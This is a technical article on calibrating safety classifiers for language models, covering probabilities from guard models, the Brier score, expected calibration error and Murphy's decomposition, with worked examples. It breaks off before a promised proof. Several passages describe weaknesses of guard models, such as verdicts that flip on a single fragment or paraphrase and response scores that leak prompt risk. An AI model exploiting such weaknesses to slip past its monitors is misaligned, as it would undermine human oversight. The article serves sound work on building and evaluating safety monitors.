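# Calibration of safety classifiers for language models: Brier score, expected calibration error and probabilistic safety labels

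## What a safety classifier's score is supposed to mean

A safety classifier for language models, or guard model, reads part of a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and classifies it as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Most guard models are themselves language models that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for this task. Companies run them alongside the assistant because its own training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around that training. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, point out that a separate check can still work when a new jailbreak succeeds against the assistant. A guard model usually bases its verdict on a number between 0 and 1. People tend to read this number as a probability,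 and one can test whether they are right to do so.

A guard model's input normally includes the policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model a numbered list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant tells him to go to the zoo and steal one. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. The prompt and the response therefore need separate verdicts, though one model can supply both.

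### Where the check happens, and how a score becomes a verdict

A developer can run a guard model on the prompt, on the finished response, or on the response while the assistant is still writing it.

Checking the prompt is easiest, because the whole text is available and the user has not seen anything yet. A check on the finished response also has the whole text, but it comes late. As *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes, a product that shows its text as it is generated must either hold the reply back until the guard is done or show it at once and accept that the user may already be reading something unsafe.

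A streaming check runs repeatedly on the part of the response generated so far (the prefix) and can halt the rest. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one variant that writes out a verdict on a prompt or a complete response, and a streaming variant with an added classification layer that produces a verdict at every token (a word or a fragment of one). *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences instead, arguing that single tokens carry too little meaning for steady decisions. Whether it checks tokens or sentences, a streaming guard can't use the text still to come. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this causes streaming guards to block replies that are sensitive but harmless and makes them less safe against jailbreaks.

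The operator turns a score into a verdict by picking a threshold, and every item that scores at or above it counts as unsafe. *PGuard* (2026) has a separate threshold for each harm category, with different settings for prompts and responses and for inputs with and without images. Streaming needs a further rule, because a single response can produce hundreds of scores. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any time. The definition of a trigger is also a setting, and Kavumba and colleagues require two unsafe predictions in a row. With a threshold of 0.5 and scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 at five successive tokens, a response is unsafe if one high score is enough but safe if two in a row are required.

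The final output is a hard label, safe or unsafe, with no probability attached, so an evaluator can only score it as 0 or 1. Some guard models expose only this label. *ShieldGemma* (2024), from a team at Google, lists this as a limitation of earlier tools, because an operator who receives only the label cannot adjust the threshold.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

The probability that a guard model gives to the verdict "unsafe" is its unsafe probability. The guard is calibrated if, for every value p,

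P(unsafe | score = p) = p.

If a safety classifier is calibrated, labelers should find that 70% of the items it scored 0.7 are unsafe, and 2% of the items it scored 0.02. Calibration is defined over groups of items, so no single item can show that a score of 0.7 was wrong.

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy. Suppose two classifiers flag the same 100 items out of a day's traffic and pass all the others, and 70 of the flagged items really are unsafe:

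| | Items flagged | Score on each flagged item | Unsafe among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100 | 0.99 | 70 |
| Classifier B | the same 100 | 0.70 | 70 |

Classifiers A and B make the same decisions, so every measure of accuracy is the same for both. But an operator who reads A's scores as probabilities expects one false alarm in the hundred and gets thirty, while B's scores would have led him to expect thirty.

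Ranking is another separate property. It is how well the scores place unsafe items above safe ones, or likely errors above unlikely ones, regardless of the size of the scores. If A and B also score the unflagged items alike, they rank everything in the same order. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes how real guards can rank unsafe examples well around the threshold in use and still assign poor probabilities. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) rescaled the confidence of six general-purpose language models, used as moderators, with one fitted number per model. This reduced their calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0 without changing any label or the order of confidence.

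A classifier can also be well calibrated but useless. If 5% of the traffic is unsafe and a guard gives every item a score of 0.05, it is perfectly calibrated but can't separate unsafe items from safe ones.

That 5% is the base rate, the share of items that are unsafe in a given dataset or stream of traffic, and it affects how likely a flagged item is to be unsafe. *SentGuard* reports that its guard detects 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences and wrongly flags 7.41% of safe ones. At those rates, about 92% of flagged responses are unsafe when half the test set is unsafe. When only 1% of the traffic is unsafe, the share falls to 11%. Test sets tend to be about half unsafe. Hu deliberately balanced his so that a model could not look good by flagging everything, and *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 guards on 79,331 items, 54.7%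 of which are unsafe. An ordinary assistant's traffic is unlikely to have such a high share of unsafe items, so a guard whose scores are well calibrated on the test set may be badly calibrated in deployment.

The Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE) are two ways to measure calibration. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. It also reflects how well the scores separate unsafe items from safe ones. To compute the ECE, one groups items with similar scores, finds the gap between predicted and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

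Much of the literature applies these measures to a slightly different number. Liu and colleagues define calibration using top-label confidence, the probability a guard gives to whichever verdict it chose. With two verdicts, this is never below 0.5. An unsafe probability of 0.2, for example, is a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.8. A guard is calibrated in their sense if 80% of its verdicts at confidence 0.8 are correct, but such a guard can still misstate the risk. Suppose it gives 100 items an unsafe probability of 0.8, and 70 of them are unsafe. It gives another 100 items an unsafe probability of 0.2, and 10 of them are unsafe. The guard is right on 70 of the first hundred and 90 of the second, which is 80% overall. This matches its confidence of 0.8 exactly, although it overstates the risk by ten percentage points in both groups.

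### The event behind the number

Treating a safety classifier's score as a probability assumes that "unsafe" refers to an event that either happens or doesn't. A probability has to refer to a particular event, and the scores in this field refer to at least three different events.

A classifier's score can mean the probability that a finished text breaks the policy, as it does in most guard-model papers. That probability depends on the policy. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ, and an operator can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flags that are right. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scores 68.9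 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The two datasets evidently use different thresholds for "unsafe", so a probability that is right for one will be wrong for the other.

A score can also mean the probability that a given reviewer would call the text unsafe. Google's Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, takes this approach. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes scores based on the impact that people may perceive in a text. On that reading, a toxicity score of 0.8 means that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants had some disagreement about 85% of comments.

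The meaning of a score depends on whether it predicts the verdict of a single rater or of a panel. *ShieldGemma* had three raters label each item and used the majority verdict. If 70% of all possible raters would call a reply unsafe, the correct probability is 0.70 for one rater drawn at random, 0.784 for a majority of three independent raters, and almost 1 for a majority of 101. A classifier calibrated for one of these events is miscalibrated for the others, even though the reply is the same.

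Harsh and colleagues provide a real example of how changing the labelling cut-off changes the event being predicted. Most of their items come with toxicity scores from Perspective, and they label such an item unsafe if its highest score is above 0.5. When they tried other cut-offs, 90.6% of the samples counted as unsafe at 0.3, but only 24.5% did at 0.7. For the guard model with the best detection rate, the share of flagged items that were unsafe fell from 96.5% at 0.3 to 33.8% at 0.7, even though the guard's outputs were the same.

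The remaining event is that a response still being generated will end up unsafe. The probability of this event, given the prefix so far, is the continuation risk. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, write it as P(J(R) = 1 | x, S), where x is the prompt, S is the state of the generation so far, R is the full response that eventually results, and J is a judge. A judge is the classifier or person that labels the finished response, and its label is the reference against which predictions are scored. Judges make mistakes, and *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which relies on an external judge, cautions that the judge's labels may not be the ground truth.

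An example from Kavumba and colleagues shows why continuation risk needs its own name. The prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" does not contain any instructions yet, so a guard that checks whether text is already unsafe may well pass it. Its continuation risk is high if the likely continuations are harmful. A low score from the first guard and a high continuation risk can both be correct, because they refer to different events. An evaluator who tests the first guard against labels for harmful continuations will find miscalibration where there may be none. Continuation risk also depends on who writes the continuation, and it is much lower for an assistant that nearly always breaks off and refuses at this point.

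*ForeSight* (2026) uses both events, in two prompts for language-model classifiers. With one prompt, the classifier decides whether a given text is harmful. With the other, it receives only the opening of a reply and predicts whether the complete reply would count as harmful. The second prompt includes an instruction to prefer "safe" if the opening is too short or ambiguous, unless it already signals concrete harm. That may be a sensible rule for a hard label, but it gives the same answer for an ambiguous opening with a 40% risk as for one with a 2% risk.

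Continuation risk also calls for a different kind of reference label, a soft label, which is a value between 0 and 1 used for training or testing. *SingProbe Technical Report*, for example, has the assistant finish the same prefix eight times. If the judge finds three of the eight continuations unsafe, the prefix gets the label 3/8, or 0.375.

### Which decisions need calibrated numbers

A fair amount of moderation needs only good ranking. If reviewers can read 500 items a day, the operator sends them the 500 with the highest scores, whether those scores run from 0.6 to 0.7 or from 0.98 to 0.99. The range also doesn't matter when the operator tunes a threshold on labelled examples, for instance to keep false alarms below 1%. Inan and colleagues evaluate Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between false flags and missed harm across all thresholds.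 That measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect miscalibration.

Calibration matters when someone acts on the size of the score, such as by setting a threshold for blocking replies. Suppose an operator judges that letting an unsafe reply through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If p is the probability that a reply is unsafe, the operator should block it when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. Using 0.1 as the threshold for the classifier's score therefore assumes that one in ten replies with that score is unsafe.

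Escalation, which passes doubtful items to a person or a slower model, can require good ranking or good calibration, depending on the rule. Escalating the least certain tenth of traffic requires good ranking, while escalating everything scored between 0.2 and 0.8 requires good calibration. The second rule would miss all thirty mistakes among the hundred items flagged by classifier A in the table above, because none of those items scores in that range.

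Calibration also matters when comparing or combining scores from different sources. A score of 0.8 from two different guards means the same risk only if both are calibrated, and for the same event. The same problem can arise within a single guard. Inan and colleagues use the highest category score as the overall score for the moderation services they compare with Llama Guard, and the *ShieldGemma* team does the same for its own models. This tends to underestimate the probability that the text breaks at least one rule. If two independent categories each score 0.5, the chance of at least one violation is 0.75, but the overall score is 0.5.

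OpenAI's *Moderation* guide tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes a statement that the service's scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their calibration tests for that reason.

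## Obtaining a probability from a guard model

Most open guard models output only a one-word label, but one can calculate a probability that a text is unsafe from the model's logits for that word. The logits are usually the best source when they are available. Otherwise, one can train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, prompt the model for a confidence score, or sample its answer to the same question several times.

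### The probabilities of the label tokens

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. At the point where a guard writes its verdict, two of the logits belong to "safe" and "unsafe". Liu and colleagues turn them into a probability by applying the softmax function to that pair alone. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s is the logit of "safe", then

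P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s).

Suppose u is 16.3 and s is 15.1. The formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − s))), so the probability depends only on the difference between u and s. Here the difference is 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77. A difference of 4.6 already gives 0.99.

The calculation also works on probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which some programming interfaces (APIs) return as logarithms. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60 and "safe" has 0.18, the other 0.22 belongs to tokens that aren't verdicts, and 0.60 / 0.78 is again 0.77. But probabilities of 0.006 and 0.0018 also give 0.77, even though almost all the probability is on other tokens, perhaps "Safe" with a capital letter. Checking that the two probabilities add up to nearly 1 before rescaling them would catch this problem.

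This method requires the guard's own prompt format and label words, which can also be "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no". A general-purpose model may put other text around its verdict, so Hu supplies the opening of the answer and reads the probabilities of the next token, where (A) means flag and (B) means do not flag.

If a guard has three labels, its unsafe probability depends on whether the middle label counts as unsafe. Suppose Qwen3Guard gives 0.5 to "safe", 0.3 to "controversial" and 0.2 to "unsafe". The unsafe probability is 0.5 in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and 0.2 in loose mode, which counts it as safe. Dropping "controversial" and rescaling the other two gives 0.29, which is wrong for both modes.

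When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its verdict token is harder to interpret because it depends on the reasoning already written. It could be close to 1 even if a second attempt would reach the opposite verdict. Hu's results don't show much harm from this, but they include only one such model with readable probabilities, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its ECE was 0.109, lower than that of any of the six general-purpose models in the main comparison.

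Label-token probabilities can also change for reasons that have little to do with risk. *Safety Reconstructed* describes an experiment on XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. The researchers revealed each prompt a tenth at a time and recalculated the score at each step. Guards that predict a verdict token often jumped from a low unsafe probability to near certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" within the prompt could reverse the verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards' safety scores also fluctuate across paraphrases of a reply, more so in smaller models.

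With general-purpose models, even the choice of answer letters can matter. Hu swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag" in tests of four models on three datasets. In four of the twelve combinations, the model switched between mostly missing harm and mostly raising false alarms. On a dataset of everyday moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the immoral actions to missing 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. One can ask the question both ways and average the probabilities, but this doubles the computation.

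### A classification head, or a likelihood ratio

Someone who has the model's weights and some labelled examples can train a classification head instead of using label words. The head is a small added layer that turns the model's hidden states into a probability. Each input token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. If the rest of the model stays frozen during training, the head is usually called a probe.

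In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe a head of this kind on a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The head averages the final hidden states of all tokens, using weights learned in training. A linear layer converts the average into one logit for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and a softmax converts those into probabilities. They trained the head together with the whole model on more than 8,000 texts built from 1,000 safety cases.

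A head's output can be just as overconfident as a ratio of two word probabilities, even though it looks more like a proper probability. Pham and colleagues added a training objective that penalises confidence when the model does poorly on other versions of the same case. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, the ECE was between 0.25 and 0.38 without this objective and between 0.06 and 0.10 with it. Both versions had the same kind of head, so the improvement evidently came from the added objective.

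*Safety Reconstructed* proposes a less common method. Its guard, LLaDA-Guard, is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words. The guard hides parts of a text and measures how well it restores them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods replaces u − s in the formula above.

This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A difference of 1.2 then gives 0.77, as before. If only 1% of the traffic is unsafe, Bayes' rule adds ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, to the difference, and the probability falls to 0.03. The method is also slower because, by default, it samples three sets of hidden words for each of the two labels, while an ordinary guard reaches its verdict token in a single pass.

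### Stated confidence and repeated answers

The remaining methods need only the model's text output. Hu prompts the model for a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10, then rescales the confidence to between 0 and 1. This confidence refers to the verdict, so "safe, 9" means an unsafe probability of about 0.1. Low confidences are hard to interpret because, read literally, "safe, 3" means an unsafe probability of 0.7, in which case the model should have answered "unsafe".

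A ten-step scale is also coarse, so many items tie and an operator can't choose to block everything above a 2% risk. Dedicated guards may not be able to state a confidence at all, since their developers trained them to write a fixed set of labels. Hu reports stated confidence only for general-purpose models.

To measure agreement, one samples several answers to the same question and counts the verdicts. Four "unsafe" answers out of five give an unsafe probability of 0.8. If the model answers directly and one samples at a temperature of 1, this share is a noisy estimate of the label-token probability. When that probability is 0.7, the share among five answers has a standard deviation of 0.2. When it is 0.99, all five answers agree 95% of the time. Repeated sampling is more useful when the token probabilities are hidden, or when the model reasons first and may reason differently each time.

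Hu compared these signals on the same items for six general-purpose models. Besides the ECE, the table shows how well each signal ranks errors, measured by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). This curve plots the error rate among the most confident 10% of items, then 20%, and so on. A lower area means that the errors are concentrated among the least confident items.

| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | AURC, token probability | AURC, stated confidence | AURC, agreement of five |
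|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

For all six models, stated confidence had the lower ECE, but token probabilities ranked errors best. Agreement ranked them worst for every model except OLMo-2-7B, where it tied with stated confidence.

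Token probabilities still seem the better choice for anyone with labelled data, because rescaling can correct the size of the scores but not their order. After Hu rescaled the token probabilities, their ECE was lower than that of stated confidence for five of the six models. The comparison slightly favours token probabilities, since he did not rescale stated confidence. Without labelled data, stated confidence may be safer to use as it is.

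Even the lowest ECE in the table, OLMo-2-7B's, is weak evidence that a model's stated confidence is informative. OLMo-2-7B was right on 68% of the items, so rating its confidence 7 out of 10 every time would have given it an ECE of about 0.02. Hu's study dates from July 2026, but it tested small and mid-sized open models from 2023–2024, and newer models may state their confidence differently.

### Unsafe probability or top-label confidence

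Each of these methods can produce either the probability p that an item is unsafe or a top-label confidence, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. The choice changes what a reliability plot shows, because the plot groups items by score and compares each group's average score with the observed frequency. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every group lies on the diagonal.

With unsafe probabilities, the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and the vertical axis shows the share of items that are unsafe. With top-label confidence, the horizontal axis starts at 0.5, as in Hu's plots, and the vertical axis shows the share of verdicts that are correct. This groups confident "safe" verdicts with equally confident "unsafe" ones.

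The guard in the previous section that overstated the risk at both 0.2 and 0.8 appears on the first plot as two points, each 0.1 below the diagonal. On the folded plot, they merge into a single point on the diagonal. The folded plot can still reveal general overconfidence.

Top-label confidence also assumes that the guard chooses the more probable label. An operator with a blocking threshold of 0.1 would block a reply with an unsafe probability of 0.3, even though the top-label confidence is 0.7 for "safe". It is therefore best to store the unsafe probability, since one can always calculate top-label confidence from it.

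### When the interface returns less

Many commercial APIs don't provide token probabilities. For this reason, Pham and colleagues could not calculate an ECE for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hu had only verdicts and stated confidence for gpt-5.4-mini. Stated confidence is the natural first choice in such cases because agreement ranked errors poorly in Hu's tests.

Some APIs return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. If "unsafe" is listed at 0.97 and "safe" is missing, the probability of "safe" can't be higher than that of the least likely token listed. If that token has probability 0.001, then the probability of "unsafe", rescaled so that "safe" and "unsafe" sum to 1, is at least 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.001), or about 0.999.

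If a service returns only a verdict, repeating the request doesn't help unless the answer varies. Rewording the text and counting how often the service flags it measures sensitivity to wording. A small labelled sample is more informative. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen flagged items and find 240 unsafe, then check 700 items that passed and find 14 unsafe, the operator can assign a probability of being unsafe of 0.80 to every flagged item and 0.02 to every item that passes. These estimates are crude but roughly calibrated while the traffic stays similar.

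The same approach works for scores that their maker does not define as probabilities, such as those of OpenAI's moderation service. An operator can rank items by these scores immediately, but needs labelled examples to convert the scores to probabilities. If reviewers label 30 of 200 items scored around 0.4 as unsafe, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of about 0.15 that an item is unsafe under their policy.

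### Checking a guard with empty input

To test how much of a score comes from the text under review, Liu and colleagues gave guards a single space as the prompt, then the word "unsafe". They also took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a space, and asked three Llama Guard models to classify the response. The table gives the probability of "safe", in percent.

| Guard | Blank prompt | Prompt "unsafe" | Blank response, safe prompts | Blank response, unsafe prompts |
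|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 | 62.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 63.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 | 62.9 | 16.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 29.4 | 9.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 53.1 | 16.5 | not tested | not tested |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 | not tested | not tested |

A blank prompt breaks no rule, so a guard model should give "safe" a probability close to 100%. WildGuard gives 99.5%, while Aegis-Guard-D (the "defensive" version of its model) gives 29.4%, which means a probability of about 70% for "unsafe". Contextual calibration uses a guard's score on the blank prompt to adjust its other scores. A guard that scores a blank prompt correctly can still be overconfident on real text.

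A more serious problem is that Llama Guard 3 gave empty replies an average unsafe probability of 0.84 when the prompt was harmful. That probability mostly reflects the risk in the prompt, so an operator would be wrong to read it as the risk in the response.

All of these guards date from 2023 and 2024. There is little published evidence on how newer guards handle empty input. Pham and colleagues use blank inputs to correct their 2026 model but don't report the probabilities it assigns to those inputs.

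*Safety Reconstructed* reports a test much like the blank-response test. Each guard classified the same safe response after a safe prompt and after an unsafe one, for 250 such pairs. The unsafe prompt raised the average unsafe probability by 0.386 for Qwen3Guard and 0.138 for Llama Guard 4, both released in 2025, so newer guards haven't all solved the problem. The increase was only 0.008 for ShieldGemma and 0.019 for NemoGuard, which both use separate templates for prompts and responses. For Llama Guard 3 it was 0.206, less than half the difference that Liu and colleagues found with blank responses, so figures from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

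## Computing the Brier score and the expected calibration error

To test a guard model's probabilities, an evaluator runs the model on items that a judge has already labelled 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe, then compares the model's probability that each item is unsafe with its label. In the example below, a guard scores ten responses, which is far too few for a real test but few enough to check the arithmetic by hand.

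| Unsafe probability | Responses | Unsafe among them | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Five of the ten responses are unsafe, so the base rate is 0.5.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and label:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of items, pᵢ is the unsafe probability of item i, yᵢ is its label, and Σ means the sum over all items. Each of the three unsafe responses scored 0.95 adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum. The one safe response with that score adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The responses at 0.95 add 0.91 in total, those at 0.65 add 0.545, and those at 0.15 add 0.79. The sum is 2.245, and dividing it by the 10 items gives a Brier score of 0.2245.

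A perfect guard has a Brier score of 0, and a guard that is always certain and always wrong has a score of 1. A guard that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every input scores 0.25 regardless of the labels. The score is the same whether it is computed from unsafe probabilities or from top-label confidence (with "correct" as the outcome), because replacing p with 1 − p and y with 1 − y leaves the squared difference unchanged.

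The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared differences for every outcome, which in his example were "rain" and "no rain". With two outcomes, his formula gives twice the modern score and runs from 0 to 2. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. In the modern form, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

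Brier's version is still in use, so comparing published figures requires checking which definition each one uses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also sum over outcomes but add a minus sign, so that higher is better. The ten responses would score 0.449 by Brier's formula and −0.449 by theirs. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better.

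### The reliability diagram and the ECE

Brier's paper also contains an early calibration check. He sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bands by their stated probability, counted how often it had rained in each band, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

A reliability diagram groups items by score into bins that span 0 to 1, for example ten bins of width 0.1. It plots each bin's share of unsafe items (vertical axis) against its average score (horizontal axis). For comparison, a diagonal line shows where the two are equal.

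The ten responses give three points: (0.15, 0.25), (0.65, 0.50) and (0.95, 0.75). The guard's scores are too low at the first point, which lies above the diagonal, and too high at the other two, which lie below it. The scores are too extreme, since they range from 0.15 to 0.95 while the observed frequencies range only from 0.25 to 0.75.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a reliability diagram does not show how many items each point represents, so they print a histogram of the scores above it. The histogram is especially useful for guard models. In the histograms Liu and colleagues drew for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most verdicts have a confidence above 0.9, so the points at lower confidence are based on relatively few items.

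The ECE reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) |fₘ − cₘ|

The sum runs over the bins. For bin m, nₘ is the number of items, fₘ is the share of them that are unsafe, and cₘ is their average score. The ten responses have gaps of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, so

ECE = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.15.

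The guard's probabilities are off by 15 percentage points on average.

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht used this binned formula in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015) to test a new method of correcting classifier scores. They used ten bins and compared predicted probabilities with the fraction of positive cases, as above. They also reported the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. For the ten responses, this error is 0.20.

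Guo and colleagues applied the ECE to neural networks that sort images and documents into many classes. They replaced the probability of one class with top-label confidence, and the share of positive cases with the share of correct predictions. Liu and colleagues use Guo's version for guard models. Here, the four responses scored 0.15 become "safe" verdicts with confidence 0.85. Three of the four are correct, so the gap is still 0.10 and the ECE is still 0.15.

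The two versions can give different values. The earlier guard that overstated the risk at both 0.8 and 0.2 has an ECE of 0.10 when the bins use unsafe probabilities and 0 when they use top-label confidence. A published ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which one it used.

Ideally, we would measure the average of |P(unsafe | score = p) − p| over all the scores the guard gives. But if scores can take any value, hardly any two items share one, and a single item isn't enough to estimate how often items with that score are unsafe. We therefore have to group items with similar scores into bins, and the ECE depends partly on how we group them.

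### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A Brier score of 0.2245 could come from a guard that separates safe and unsafe responses badly, or from one that separates them well but attaches the wrong numbers. In 1973, Murphy published a decomposition that distinguishes these cases. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, derives it by calculating the Brier score for three sets of forecasts on the same labels:

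- The guard's own scores have a Brier score of 0.2245.
- If the observed frequency of each group (0.75, 0.50 or 0.25) replaces its score, the Brier score is 0.20.
- If every response gets the base rate of 0.5, the Brier score is 0.25.

The reliability term is the guard's Brier score minus the Brier score of the group frequencies, 0.2245 − 0.20 = 0.0245. It measures how much miscalibration adds to the guard's Brier score, so lower is better despite the term's name.

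The resolution term is the Brier score from predicting the base rate for every response minus the Brier score from predicting each group's share of unsafe responses, 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. It measures how much knowing a response's group improves the predictions, so higher is better. If all three groups had contained the same share of unsafe responses, the resolution would have been 0.

The uncertainty term is the Brier score of the base rate itself, 0.25. It depends only on the test set, so the guard cannot affect it. Putting the terms together,

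Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.0245 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.2245.

Murphy's own formulas give the same values directly from the table. With f for the base rate, they are:

reliability = Σ (nₘ/n)(fₘ − cₘ)² = 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0245

resolution = Σ (nₘ/n)(fₘ − f)² = 0.4 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.0625 = 0.05

uncertainty = f(1 − f) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The reliability term uses the same gaps as the ECE but squares them, so a few large gaps count for more than many small ones. With the same bins, the ECE can't exceed the square root of the reliability term, which is 0.157 here.

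Murphy's three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all the items in a group have the same score. Otherwise the evaluator has to use the average score of each bin, and Siegert explains that the terms then add up to the Brier score of those averages. With two bins split at 0.5, for example, the upper bin holds the six responses scored 0.95 or 0.65, which average 0.85, and the terms add up to 0.2325 instead of 0.2245. Siegert's subtractions avoid this discrepancy because they start from the Brier score of the original scores.

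The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores across datasets. If 1% of a test set is unsafe, a guard that gives every item a score of 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.0099, far lower than the 0.2245 on the ten responses, even though it doesn't distinguish unsafe items from safe ones. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same cases. Forecasters often report a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. The guard's skill score on the ten responses, with the base rate as the reference, is (0.25 − 0.2245) / 0.25, or about 0.10.

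Since the Brier score of the group frequencies can't be negative, the reliability term is never larger than the Brier score, and any upper limit on the Brier score also applies to the reliability term. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) reports such limits, at 95% confidence, for five guard models fine-tuned on four benchmarks. The limits apply to the models' Brier scores on new responses from the same source, and the paper presents them as guarantees of calibration as well as accuracy. The decomposition supports this, but the guarantee of calibration can be loose. For the ten responses, even a limit equal to the Brier score, 0.2245, would allow a reliability term nine times as large as the actual one.

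### The same responses with other scores

Changing the scores while keeping the labels shows how the two measures react.

| Scores given to the ten responses | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard's own | 0.0245 | 0.0500 | 0.2245 | 0.15 |
| Hard labels, threshold 0.5 | 0.0917 | 0.0417 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Group frequencies | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

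With a threshold of 0.5, the six responses scored 0.95 or 0.65 become 1 and the other four become 0. Two of the six are safe and one of the four is unsafe, so the guard makes three mistakes. The squared difference is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct verdict, so the Brier score is 3/10. The ECE is also 3/10, since the two false alarms account for the whole gap in the upper group and the missed response accounts for the whole gap in the lower one. With hard labels, both measures always equal the error rate.

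The hard labels have a worse reliability term because they are equivalent to predicted probabilities of 0 or 1. They also have a slightly worse resolution term because the threshold merges the responses scored 0.95 with those scored 0.65, which were unsafe less often.

Replacing scores with group frequencies removes the miscalibration and leaves the resolution unchanged. The Brier score falls only to 0.20 because the groups still mix safe and unsafe responses. The ECE of 0 is somewhat artificial because the same ten labels are used to correct the scores and to test them. The frequencies would differ on new responses.

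The last row has an ECE of 0 as well, although its scores contain no information about individual responses.

### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability and the ECE may not

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. He wrote that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". A short proof shows that the Brier score meets this requirement.

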